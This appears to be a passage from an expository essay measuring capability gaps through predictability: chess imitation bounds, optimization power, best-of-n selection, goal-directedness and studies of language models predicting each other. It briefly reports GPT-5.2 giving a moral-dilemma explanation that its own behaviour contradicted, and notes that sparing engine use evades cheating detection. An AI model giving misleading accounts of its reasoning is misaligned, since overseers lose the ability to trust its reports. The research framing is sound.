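*Pinsker's inequality* then limits how different those games can be. For any event, such as a win, the probabilities in the two cases can differ by at most √(K/2). Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the same limit applies to the expected scores:

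d ≤ √(K/2), or K ≥ 2d²

If the copying player is 400 Elo points weaker than the target, and each plays another copy of the target with colors alternating, the copying player's expected score is 0.09 and the target's is 0.50. The difference is 0.41, so K is at least 2 × 0.41², or about 0.33 nats. That is about 0.5 bits per game, or 0.012 bits per move if the target makes 40 moves.

Pinsker's inequality is simple but loose when the gap is large. We can get a stronger limit by replacing each game with the toss of a coin whose chance of heads equals the score. This can't make the two sets of games easier to tell apart, so K must be at least the divergence between the two coins. If s is the copying player's expected score against the target, then

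K ≥ −½ ln(4s(1 − s))

The two limits, converted to bits per game, are:

| Gap in Elo points | Copying player's expected score | Minimum excess from Pinsker | Minimum excess from the coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 2.34 |

Even the stronger limit requires only 0.06 bits per move at a gap of 800 points. A different opponent changes the figures only slightly. If the opponent is rated halfway between the two players, a 400-point gap gives a difference in expected score of 0.52, and Pinsker's inequality requires 0.78 bits per game.

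These limits depend on the copying player's strength, but we usually want limits based on the predictor's. A predictor that can produce its forecasts during a game and draw moves from them can play at least as well as the copying player. If such a predictor is 400 points weaker than the target, the copying player is at least that much weaker, so the limits apply to the predictor too. A predictor that gets an hour for each forecast but only three minutes for each move of its own may play worse than the copying player, so the limits may not apply to it.

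A similar limit applies to the move agreement rate. Suppose a player always makes the move he thinks the target is most likely to make. His games will match the target's until his first wrong prediction, so the difference in expected score can't be larger than the average number of wrong predictions per game. A 400-point gap requires at least 0.41 wrong predictions per game, or about one in every 98 moves. This limit therefore allows a player who correctly predicts about 99 percent of the moves to be 400 points weaker than the target.

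### A few decisive moves

Such a player is realistic, because a few bad moves can decide many games. Suppose an engine never blunders, and a predictor assigns 98 percent probability to the engine's actual move in every position and 2 percent to a losing move. The excess is only 0.03 bits per move, but the copying player plays 40 moves without a blunder in only 45 percent of games. If it scores half a point on average in those games and nothing in the others, its expected score is 0.22, a gap of about 217 Elo points.

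Keren (2026) measured how much a few strong moves are worth in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* He had two copies of Stockfish, both set to an Elo rating of 1500, play each other, and let a version rated 3190 choose a limited number of White's moves. White's average score, over a million games in each case, was 0.515 without help, 0.705 with one helper move at a well-chosen moment, and 0.822 with two such moves. By the Elo formula, these gains are worth about 140 and 255 rating points.

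The helper's timing was essential. In the most successful method, the helper estimated how much a strong move would improve the final result, compared this with what it expected from a later opportunity, and stepped in only when waiting looked worse. When Keren let the helper choose five moves at random moments, White scored only 0.585, a gain of about 50 points. Most of the helper's strength therefore came from a small number of positions. The figures for people may be different, because a weakened Stockfish makes mistakes by sometimes choosing an inferior move at random.

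A predictor who expected an ordinary 1500-rated player might hardly notice such help. If he gave the helper's one move a probability of 1/64, his surprisal on it would be 6 bits. That would add at most 0.15 bits per move to his average over 40 moves, and normal variation between games could easily hide it.

Simulations in *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) support this for a related statistic, the quality of the moves. The simulated cheater consulted an engine only in the hardest positions. Even when half the moves in a game came from the engine, the cheater's game looked more suspicious than an honest one only 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Over a whole match, the test reliably caught cheaters who used the engine for about a third of their moves, but those who used it for a handful of moves per game were very hard to catch.

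A capability gap therefore guarantees only a little unpredictability. The converse is false, because an agent can be very unpredictable without being more capable. Suppose two engines are equally strong, and one of them uses a secret key to choose between two equally good moves in every position. A predictor without the key has an excess of 1 bit per move, or 40 bits per game. That is more than 80 times the minimum that Pinsker's inequality requires for a 400-point gap, even though there is no gap between these engines.

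The limits can still give a guarantee if the excess is extremely small. If a predictor's excess is 0.01 bits per move over 40 moves, Pinsker's inequality implies that its copying player is at most about 330 points weaker than the target. But once the excess reaches 0.018 bits per move, the inequality no longer rules out any gap. The stronger limit always rules out some gaps, but at 1 bit per move it rules out only those above about 9,900 points. Even the two small versions of Maia-3 compared earlier differ by 0.05 bits per move, so such a guarantee would require far better predictors, and far better estimates of the target's own entropy, than chess research has now.

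### Imitators that outplay the players they copy

An agent can predict a player's moves well and still be stronger than that player. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each of the original Maia networks plays above the level of the people it learned from. They compare playing the network trained on 1100-rated players to playing a committee of such players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

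Suppose that in some position each committee member finds the right move 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among 19 bad ones. A network that learns these probabilities exactly and picks its moves according to them will also be right 60 percent of the time. But if the network always plays the move it considers most likely, it will be right every time, because no single mistake is as common as the right move.

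Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea with networks that learned chess by predicting the text of game records from Lichess. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers then varied the *temperature*, which controls how random the network's choices are. At a temperature of 1, the network draws moves from the probabilities it learned, as RandomBlue does. Near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move. At that setting, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of around 1500, well above everyone they had learned from. The ratings are approximate because they are based on 300 games per network against Stockfish.

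They also proved that, in a simplified setting, an imitator needs a lower temperature to outperform the best expert. If it reproduces the average probabilities of a group of experts exactly, its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have made the choice in each situation. Without that assumption, the imitator might do better by giving more weight to whichever experts usually handle a situation.

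The improvement in Zhang and colleagues' experiments came mainly from a few positions, which fits Keren's results. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised the network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 percent.

The network limited to 1500 didn't outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games weren't diverse enough, since players' moves in common positions varied less when the data included stronger players. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, while a 1500-rated player may lack knowledge that a 2000-rated player has. Voting can remove random mistakes, but it can't supply an idea that nobody in the group has had. The researchers therefore caution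 that their result isn't evidence that a model could find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this effect "skill denoising" and notes that it works only if the errors are uncorrelated. Many chess players make some of the same mistakes. When someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25 percent of the time, according to Anderson and colleagues. If a bad move is more popular than the right one, always choosing the most likely move makes the imitator worse. According to the taxonomy, imitators can also outdo their sources by learning each subject from the experts who know it best, or by combining knowledge that different experts hold.

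An imitator that removes noise becomes a stronger player but a worse predictor. In the committee example, the network that copies the players exactly has an average surprisal of 2.67 bits, all of it due to the players' own randomness. Another network might give the right move a probability of 99 percent and divide the rest evenly among the 19 bad moves. If it drew its moves from these probabilities, it would play far better than any member of the committee, but its average surprisal at their moves would be 4.37 bits. The extra 1.70 bits are excess cross-entropy. Since the predictor is the stronger player here, a large excess doesn't show which side is more capable.

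The copying player's strength is also only a lower bound on what the predictor could do. Jiao and colleagues looked for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, in Maia-2's internal state while it predicted players of different ratings. Simple classifiers detected the concepts with about 96 percent accuracy, which varied by only about half a percentage point between ratings. The internal state therefore contained nearly the same information about the board when the network predicted a novice's blunder as when it predicted an expert's best move. Retraining the network's last layer had brought an improvement at low ratings, and most of that improvement remained when the researchers retrained the layer using only the internal states for the strongest players.

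## Measures that start from the agent's goal

A club player is equally surprised by the moves of Deep Blue and RandomBlue. To tell the programs apart, we can start from the goal, winning the game, and work out how unlikely it would be to do as well by chance.

### Optimization power

The best-known version of this calculation comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, find the share of them that are at least as good as the outcome the agent achieved, and take minus the logarithm:

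optimization power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or 1/4, are at least that good, so the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would give 3 bits and the worst would give zero, since all eight are at least as good as the worst. Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, quotes the more extreme case of a solution so good that finding its equal would take a million random tries. Its optimization power is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits.

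Optimization power is itself a surprisal. It is how surprised you would be to learn that the outcome was at least this good if you believed it came about by chance, so it doesn't depend on the predictor's actual forecast. Suppose Deep Blue beats a club player who gave it a 99 percent chance of winning, so his surprisal at the result is 0.014 bits. If a program that picked legal moves at random would beat him once in a million games, Deep Blue's win has an optimization power of 19.9 bits. RandomBlue and the program that picks its moves with a secret key nearly always lose to him, and a loss has an optimization power of zero, however much the moves surprised him.

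Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to call something an optimizer when we can't predict its intermediate steps but can predict a narrow final outcome, even after we have interfered with it. This is close to Vingean uncertainty. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify, because "it always lands heads" is a simpler description than "it wants to land heads".

### Choosing the preferences and counting the outcomes

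To calculate optimization power, we need to know what the agent prefers. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson points out that if we can choose the preferences freely, we can explain any behavior as the optimization of something. For example, thirty coin tosses always produce some sequence, and if we assume a mind wanted exactly that sequence, its optimization power was 30 bits.

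Yudkowsky answers that a description of the agent's preferences must shorten our description of events by more than its own length. Spelling out the sequence takes 30 bits, which cancels the 30 bits of apparent success. But if the next 30 tosses produce the same sequence, the hypothesis predicts another 30 bits with almost no added description. He adds that most optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, so we can infer their preferences from early observations and test that inference on later ones.

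But a result that chance would rarely produce isn't always evidence of an optimizer. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines that we know any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

Optimization power also depends on how many outcomes we count. If I want to open a book at its first page and I succeed, my optimization power is 7 bits when the book has 128 pages and 10 bits when it has 1,024, although the task is equally easy. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The optimization power of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the default probability of doing at least as well. We score an action with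 uncertain results by averaging the optimization power over its possible outcomes.

This only moves the difficulty to choosing the default distribution. A commenter on the review gives the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. To say how much less likely a taco is in the desert, we already need to know how hard it is to get one there, which is close to what we wanted to measure. The default is easier to choose in chess, where we can run a program that plays random legal moves and count its wins.

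### How much better the outcome is

Armstrong objects that optimization power measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI would be nothing to fear if its solution were ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

Several people replied that this is a fact about the problem. Suppose every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half have a value of at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to find one of these, and another hundred bits can't add more than 0.01. I think the reply is right if we want to compare two agents' abilities, and Armstrong is right if we want to know how much the difference matters.

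We need a *utility function* to take the size of the improvement into account. It assigns each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average. As with temperature, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so a sensible measure shouldn't change if we double all the utilities or add 90 to each of them. Several proposed measures fail this requirement.

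In 2012 Alex Altair tentatively suggested dividing the rate at which expected utility changes by its current size:

optimization power = (rate of change of expected utility) / |expected utility|

If an agent raises expected utility from 10 to 12 in an hour, it scores about 0.2 per hour. If we add 90 to every utility, the same gain is from 100 to 102 and the agent scores 0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the agent's options would remove the effect of the added constant, but the result would depend on which options we listed and would no longer be in bits.

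*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each utility from the worst outcome. Write p(y) for the default probability of outcome y, u(y) for its utility and u_min for the utility of the worst outcome. The score for achieving outcome x is minus the logarithm of this fraction:

(Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_min), over outcomes at least as good as x) / (the same sum over all outcomes)

This measure was meant to give more credit for a second-best outcome that is nearly as good as the best, but it gives none when there are three equally likely outcomes. The worst adds nothing to either sum, so the second-best always scores zero. The best scores 0.93 bits if the utilities are 0, 9 and 10, but only 0.14 bits if they are 0, 1 and 10, so an agent gets less credit for the best outcome when it is much better than the others.

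The review rejects this version for a different reason, which is that the score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. If we add an imaginary disaster with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero to the outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10, the score for the best one rises from 0.14 to 1.58 bits. (According to the review, such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. In fact the score approaches Yudkowsky's original optimization power, which is log₂ 3 here.)

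John Wentworth proposes converting utilities into probabilities, with each outcome's probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. An agent that maximizes its expected utility then also minimizes the cross-entropy between the outcomes it produces and these probabilities. This connects goals to bits, but one unit of utility always corresponds to one bit, so doubling the scale of the utilities doubles the bits, and we still have no natural unit. The review ends without a measure that avoids all these problems.

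### Cost, money and luck

Tim Tyler, another commenter on *Optimization*, observes that if we ignore the time and resources used, the best method is usually to try every possibility. One reply, under Armstrong's post, is that we score what the agent achieves with the time and hardware it has. If someone is going to smash an AI in a year, and the AI spends that year on an exhaustive search it can't finish, it will achieve nothing and have no optimization power.

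Yudkowsky also separates optimization power from intelligence. Optimization power is the ability to shape the world, and intelligence is the efficient use of time, computing power, senses and limbs to do so. Someone who loses his limbs becomes less powerful without becoming less intelligent.

Even with the time limit fixed, bits are a poor guide to difficulty. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, pointed out that a tiny target in an enormous space is trivial to find if the search space slopes smoothly toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible. A commenter on Armstrong's post compares subtraction with a logic puzzle. The subtraction problem is to find the 64-bit number that gives a certain total when added to a known number, and the puzzle is to find the only setting of 64 switches that satisfies a long list of logical conditions. One answer in 2⁶⁴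 works in each case, so both solutions have an optimization power of 64 bits. A pocket calculator can do the subtraction, but no known method solves every such puzzle efficiently.

*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) complains that the discussion makes no use of computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. One commenter there suggests measuring *regret* instead:

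regret = payoff of the best strategy − payoff of the strategy used

We can restrict the comparison to strategies that finish within a time limit, so that an agent isn't penalized for failing to do something impossibly slow. But we need to know how well the best strategy would do, and we don't know that for an agent stronger than anything else we have. In the same discussion, Armstrong calls optimization power a good informal concept, as long as people don't take it too literally.

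Hanson asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he doesn't equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain. To measure a capability gap, we would have to give both agents the same money and tools, or accept that the measure includes differences in those resources.

Luck is easier to deal with. We should judge an agent by its average optimization power over many attempts. Someone who wins a lottery with odds of one in a million has an optimization power of 19.9 bits, but the losers have zero, so the average per ticket is only 0.00002 bits.

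### The best of sixteen

Even the average can be misleading, because "bits of optimization" can refer to several different quantities. One example is *best-of-n selection*, which means taking n random samples from a source and keeping the best. Developers use it to improve a language model's answers, for example by having the model write 16 answers and showing the user only the one that a scoring program rates highest.

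We might say that keeping the best of 16 answers applies log₂ 16, or 4 bits, of optimization. We could also use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far selection moves the distribution of answers, or use the expected optimization power with the unselected answers as the default. To calculate either of these, give each answer a rank r, the share of the source's answers that are at least as good. For a random answer, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, the probability density of r is n(1 − r)^(n−1), because any of the n samples can have that rank and the other n − 1 must all be worse.

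The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, and the expected optimization power is the average of −ln r. In nats, they are

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

expected optimization power = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For 16 samples, the divergence is ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84 nats (2.65 bits), while the expected optimization power is 3.38 nats (4.88 bits).

| Samples | log₂ of the number of samples | Divergence (bits) | Expected optimization power (bits) |
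|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 3.01 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 2.65 | 4.88 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 10.80 |

A single random answer has an expected optimization power of 1.44 bits, because some random answers are very good by luck and none can score below zero. Divergence is zero for random answers, but it doesn't distinguish selecting good answers from selecting bad ones. If we kept the worst of 16 answers, the divergence would still be 2.65 bits, while the expected optimization power would fall to 0.09 bits.

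The formula for the divergence is also an upper limit. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed this after many papers had used the formula as if it were exact. It is nearly exact when the source rarely produces the same answer twice. But if a source has only two answers, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time, selection can at most make the good answer certain, which is a divergence of 1 bit. The formula gives 2.65 bits for 16 samples and keeps growing with more.

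### The predictor's own play as the baseline

Almost any competent agent has high optimization power compared with random choice. Suppose a chess puzzle requires four particular moves in a row, with 20 legal moves each time. A player choosing at random would solve it once in 160,000 tries, so a correct solution has an optimization power of 17.3 bits. The same solution has only 2 bits compared with a club player who solves such puzzles a quarter of the time, and 0 bits compared with an engine that always solves them.

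*Measuring Optimization Power* notes that people do something similar when they judge how impressive a solution is. They give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find them very hard. We can make this exact by using the predictor's own attempts as the default distribution:

predictor-relative optimization power = −log₂ (chance that the predictor would do at least as well)

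If the chance is 1 in 64, the result is 6 bits, and the predictor would need 64 attempts on average to do as well as the target did, or about 190 for a 95 percent chance of doing so.

Suppose the predictor forecasts the target by asking what he would do himself, and knows accurately how often he makes each choice. Then his surprisal at the target's moves is at least as large as the predictor-relative optimization power. This is because repeating the target's exact moves is only one way of doing as well as the target, so his chance of doing as well is at least as high as his chance of making those moves.

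The two measures differ when there are other, equally good ways of doing the task. In the puzzle with one solution, the club player has a 1/4 chance of playing the winning moves, so his surprisal and the predictor-relative optimization power are both 2 bits. If there were two winning sequences and he had a 1/8 chance of finding each, his surprisal would be 3 bits whichever one the target played, but the predictor-relative optimization power would still be 2 bits. The extra bit comes from the target's choice between two equally good solutions, so it shouldn't count toward the capability gap.

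Predictor-relative optimization power has an advantage as a measure of the gap between the target and the predictor: it isn't raised by random choices between equally good options or by differences of style that don't affect the result. But it isn't zero when the two agents are equally good. If every attempt has a slightly different quality, the target's attempts then average 1.44 bits, for the same reason that a single random answer does.

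We can avoid this by using how often the target beats the predictor. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n samples beats a single sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and it reaches this limit when ties are negligible. If the target's attempt is better than the predictor's in a share w of comparisons, we can therefore match it to the best of

n = w/(1 − w)

attempts by the predictor. Equal agents have w = 1/2 and n = 1, so log₂ n is zero. If the target wins 16 comparisons out of 17, n is 16 and log₂ n is 4 bits.

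If the target does as well as the best of n attempts by the predictor, its odds of beating a single attempt are n to 1. The Elo formula also converts a rating gap into odds, so we can calculate n from the gap. A gap of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, so the target does as well as the best of 10 attempts. At 800 points it does as well as the best of 100. Each doubling of the number of attempts adds about 120 points to the gap. This conversion works for tasks such as essays, where a judge can compare two attempts and say which is better. It doesn't work for chess games, because a player who loses 15 games and wins one can't count only the win.

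The comparison with repeated attempts also assumes that the predictor's attempts vary enough. A player who has never heard of some tactic may miss it every time. If the predictor can never do as well, the predictor-relative optimization power is infinite, so we learn that there is a gap but not how large it is. In practice we would stop after some number of failures. After 1,000 failures in a row, we could be 95 percent confident that the chance of success is below about 0.3 percent, and so that the optimization power is above about 8.4 bits.

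The score also has a ceiling if we record only a few kinds of result. Suppose the club player beats a certain opponent in 1 percent of their games. Any target that beats this opponent scores 6.6 bits for the win, whether it is a good human player or the best engine in the world. To tell stronger targets apart, we would have to keep finding harder tasks whose results someone could still judge.

A high score does not make an agent unpredictable. A tennis fan could never match a champion's serve but can know exactly where it will go.

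### How well a goal predicts behavior

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues return to forecasting the agent's behavior, but they build the forecast from a goal. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

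To calculate it, we first choose a utility function that the agent might be pursuing. An agent can pursue a goal well or badly, so for each level of success we find the most random behavior that achieves it. This way the forecast assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, the probability of action d is

exp(β × expected utility of d) / (sum of the same expression over all available actions)

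Here β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. We use whichever β predicts the agent best, and compare the forecast with a blind guess:

MEG = average of [ln(forecast probability of the action taken) − ln(1/number of actions)]

One measure is the cross-entropy of a blind guesser minus that of the best forecast based on the goal, in nats. For a series of decisions, we add up these differences and account for how each action affects later choices.

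MacDermott and colleagues illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of a corridor. There is a piece of cheese at the left or right end, each with a probability of one half, and the mouse can see where it is. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best β is ln 2, which makes the forecast probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the average log probability is

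0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A blind guess between left and right gives ln(1/2) = −0.69. The MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the forecast can be certain and always right, so the MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

This measure solves the problem with units that Altair and the review had. If we double all the utilities, the best β halves, and the forecast stays the same. An agent that can't affect the utility has a MEG of zero. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative when the agent does worse than random.

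"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach one corner without falling off a cliff while the wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. When the agent chose more of its actions at random, its MEG fell toward zero. A second test kept the agent's behavior optimal but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. MEG for the true goal fell again, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for that goal.

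If we don't know the goal, we can try many utility functions and use the one with the highest score. This changed the result of the second test, where the score stayed high even when the true goal was large. The agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal containing only those squares predicted its behavior well.

Hanson's objection applies here too. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly directed at the goal of doing that, so we have to look for goals about something other than the agent's actions, such as the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very insightful to measure how directed a language model is toward the text it writes. They also warn that two nearly identical agents can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment.

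MEG doesn't measure capability. The mouse gets the highest possible score for solving a trivial problem, and a longer task allows a higher score because it contains more decisions. The rationality parameter, β, is closer to a measure of skill. With its simplest settings, Regan's model of chess players is the same formula, with an engine's evaluations as the utilities and β equal to 1/s. The player with s = 0.5 has a β of 2 per pawn, and the stronger player with s = 0.25 has a β of 4 per pawn.

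### Perfect play and the observer

An agent that pursues a goal perfectly is completely predictable to an observer who knows the goal and can work out the best action, as long as there is only one best action. An observer who can see the cheese has a cross-entropy of 0.50 nats when the mouse is right 80 percent of the time, and zero when it is always right. An observer who can't see the cheese has a cross-entropy of 0.69 nats in both cases. The better mouse is therefore more predictable only to the observer who can see the cheese.

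In chess everyone can see the board and knows that the engine is playing to win, so observers differ in how well they can work out the best move. Suppose an engine always plays the only best move among 20 legal ones. Its MEG is log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits per move. A perfect player could forecast all its moves. The club player from earlier examples has an average surprisal of about 2.5 bits if his forecast is calibrated, so his knowledge of chess lowers his surprisal by 1.8 bits from 4.3. A beginner who knows the goal equally well but has no idea which moves are good would have to guess blindly, and his surprisal would stay at 4.3 bits.

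MacDermott and colleagues' method needs access to the environment so that we can run different behaviors in it and see what they achieve. This is easy for a small grid, but the researchers expect the calculation to become intractable in large problems. If the target is stronger than our best evaluator, we will sometimes give a low value to an excellent move. A forecast based on these values will be wrong, and the β that fits best will be too low. We might conclude that the target was pursuing its goal carelessly when it was pursuing it better than we could tell.

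## What happens when people and language models predict language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from chess. If language models also become harder to predict as they become more capable, a given predictor should make more mistakes about a strong model than about a weak one. In the main recent test, however, the predictors made the most mistakes about the weakest models.

*Simulatability* is how accurately an observer can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers first proposed it to measure how well people could predict a model after reading explanations of its behavior. Studies with people are slow and expensive, so most recent work uses language models as the predictors, and there is much less evidence about how well people predict.

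The best-known human study is about predicting whether a model will answer correctly, not what exactly it will say. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people who had seen what a model got right or wrong judged where else it would succeed. People generalized in consistent ways, but the models' performance didn't always match their expectations. When mistakes mattered a lot, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to trust it with. For example, someone who has watched a model solve a hard physics problem may wrongly trust it with easy arithmetic. A chess rating lets us forecast results confidently because an engine that beats grandmasters also beats beginners. If a model's abilities are uneven, predicting its results, the supposedly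 easy half of Vingean uncertainty, can fail too.

### Forecasts with and without an explanation

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict each other's answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, one model, the target, reads a description of a patient and answers whether he has heart disease. Another model, the predictor, reads the same description, the target's answer, and a description of a second patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. It then predicts the target's answer for the second patient, first without the target's explanation of its first answer and then with it.

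The *simulatability gain* is the improvement:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

An accurate predictor has less room to improve, so the researchers also divide the gain by the largest one possible:

normalized simulatability gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Going from 50 to 60 percent accuracy is a normalized gain of 20 percent, and going from 80 to 90 percent is a normalized gain of 50 percent.

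The study used 18 targets, five predictors and 7,000 pairs of similar questions about health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0 to 36.5 percent of the possible gain, depending on the target.

The formula takes 100 percent as the highest possible accuracy, but the limit, called the noise ceiling, is lower when the target answers inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues ran two targets repeatedly to find this ceiling. Their figures imply that a perfect predictor would be right about 94 percent of the time for Qwen 3 32B and 97 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The real predictors reached only 81 percent for each, even with explanations, so most of their errors weren't due to the targets' randomness.

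Some explanations were misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. For the ten targets with published figures, all five predictors were wrong in 6 to 15 percent of cases after reading the explanation, though some of the predictors might have been wrong without it.

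### Are stronger models harder to predict?

The accuracy without explanations is the better guide to how predictable each target is. These are the averages over the five predictors, in percent:

| Target | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.2 | 71.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3 | 76.7 | 24.2 |
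| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2 | 80.3 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.9 | 82.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6 | 81.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4 | 81.8 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 |
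| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5 | 81.8 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

Accuracy rises with capability among the small models and then levels off. The three smallest targets are the three hardest to predict. Among the larger ones there is no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.5 is easier to predict than its smaller siblings, while Gemini 3 Pro is 3 points harder than Gemini 3 Flash. (Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the five predictors, and so was partly predicting itself, which may have helped.)

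I don't think this refutes Vingean uncertainty, because a test with yes-or-no questions would tend to give this result anyway. Suppose a predictor ignores the target and uses his own answer to each question as his forecast. He is right 80 percent of the time, and his mistakes are independent of the target's. If the target is right 60 percent of the time, his forecast is correct in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56 percent of cases. If the target is right 95 percent of the time, his forecast is correct in 77 percent. With two possible answers and independent mistakes, any predictor who does this and is right more than half the time will forecast a more accurate target better, even if the target is far more capable than he is.

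The smallest Qwen model was also hard to predict, for a reason unrelated to sophistication. It gave nearly the same answer to everything, so repeating its first answer would presumably have been right most of the time, but the predictors kept expecting it to respond to the details of the case. They made the same mistake with other targets. When a target kept its answer, predictors without the explanation wrongly forecast a change 17 to 39 percent of the time. Explanations cut this error by about a third to a half.

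How capable the predictor was made a larger difference:

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 23 |

The best predictor was 14 points more accurate than the worst without explanations, while the easiest target was only 11 points easier to predict than the hardest. GPT-5 mini did slightly better without explanations than Qwen 3 32B did with them. We would expect this from a measure of capability, since a better predictor should make fewer errors. But the comparison is a little rough because the researchers ran the two best predictors on only about a sixth as many pairs as the others.

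The gain from explanations is harder to interpret, because a low gain can mean either that the explanations are poor or that the predictor hardly needed them. Stronger predictors gained less from the same explanations, even after normalization, probably because they had already worked out some of what the explanations contained.

### Predictors that do the task themselves

A predictor can score well without any information about the target. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied language models that predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as those that sort biographies by profession or reviews by sentiment. They chose test items so that the classifier had mislabeled half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would match the classifier 50 percent of the time.

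Some predictors saw only the task description and the category names, with no examples of the classifier's behavior. They still matched it more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets, so they reproduced at least 40 percent of its errors. Goel and colleagues found that capable language models often share mistakes, and here the predictors evidently shared some with the classifiers.

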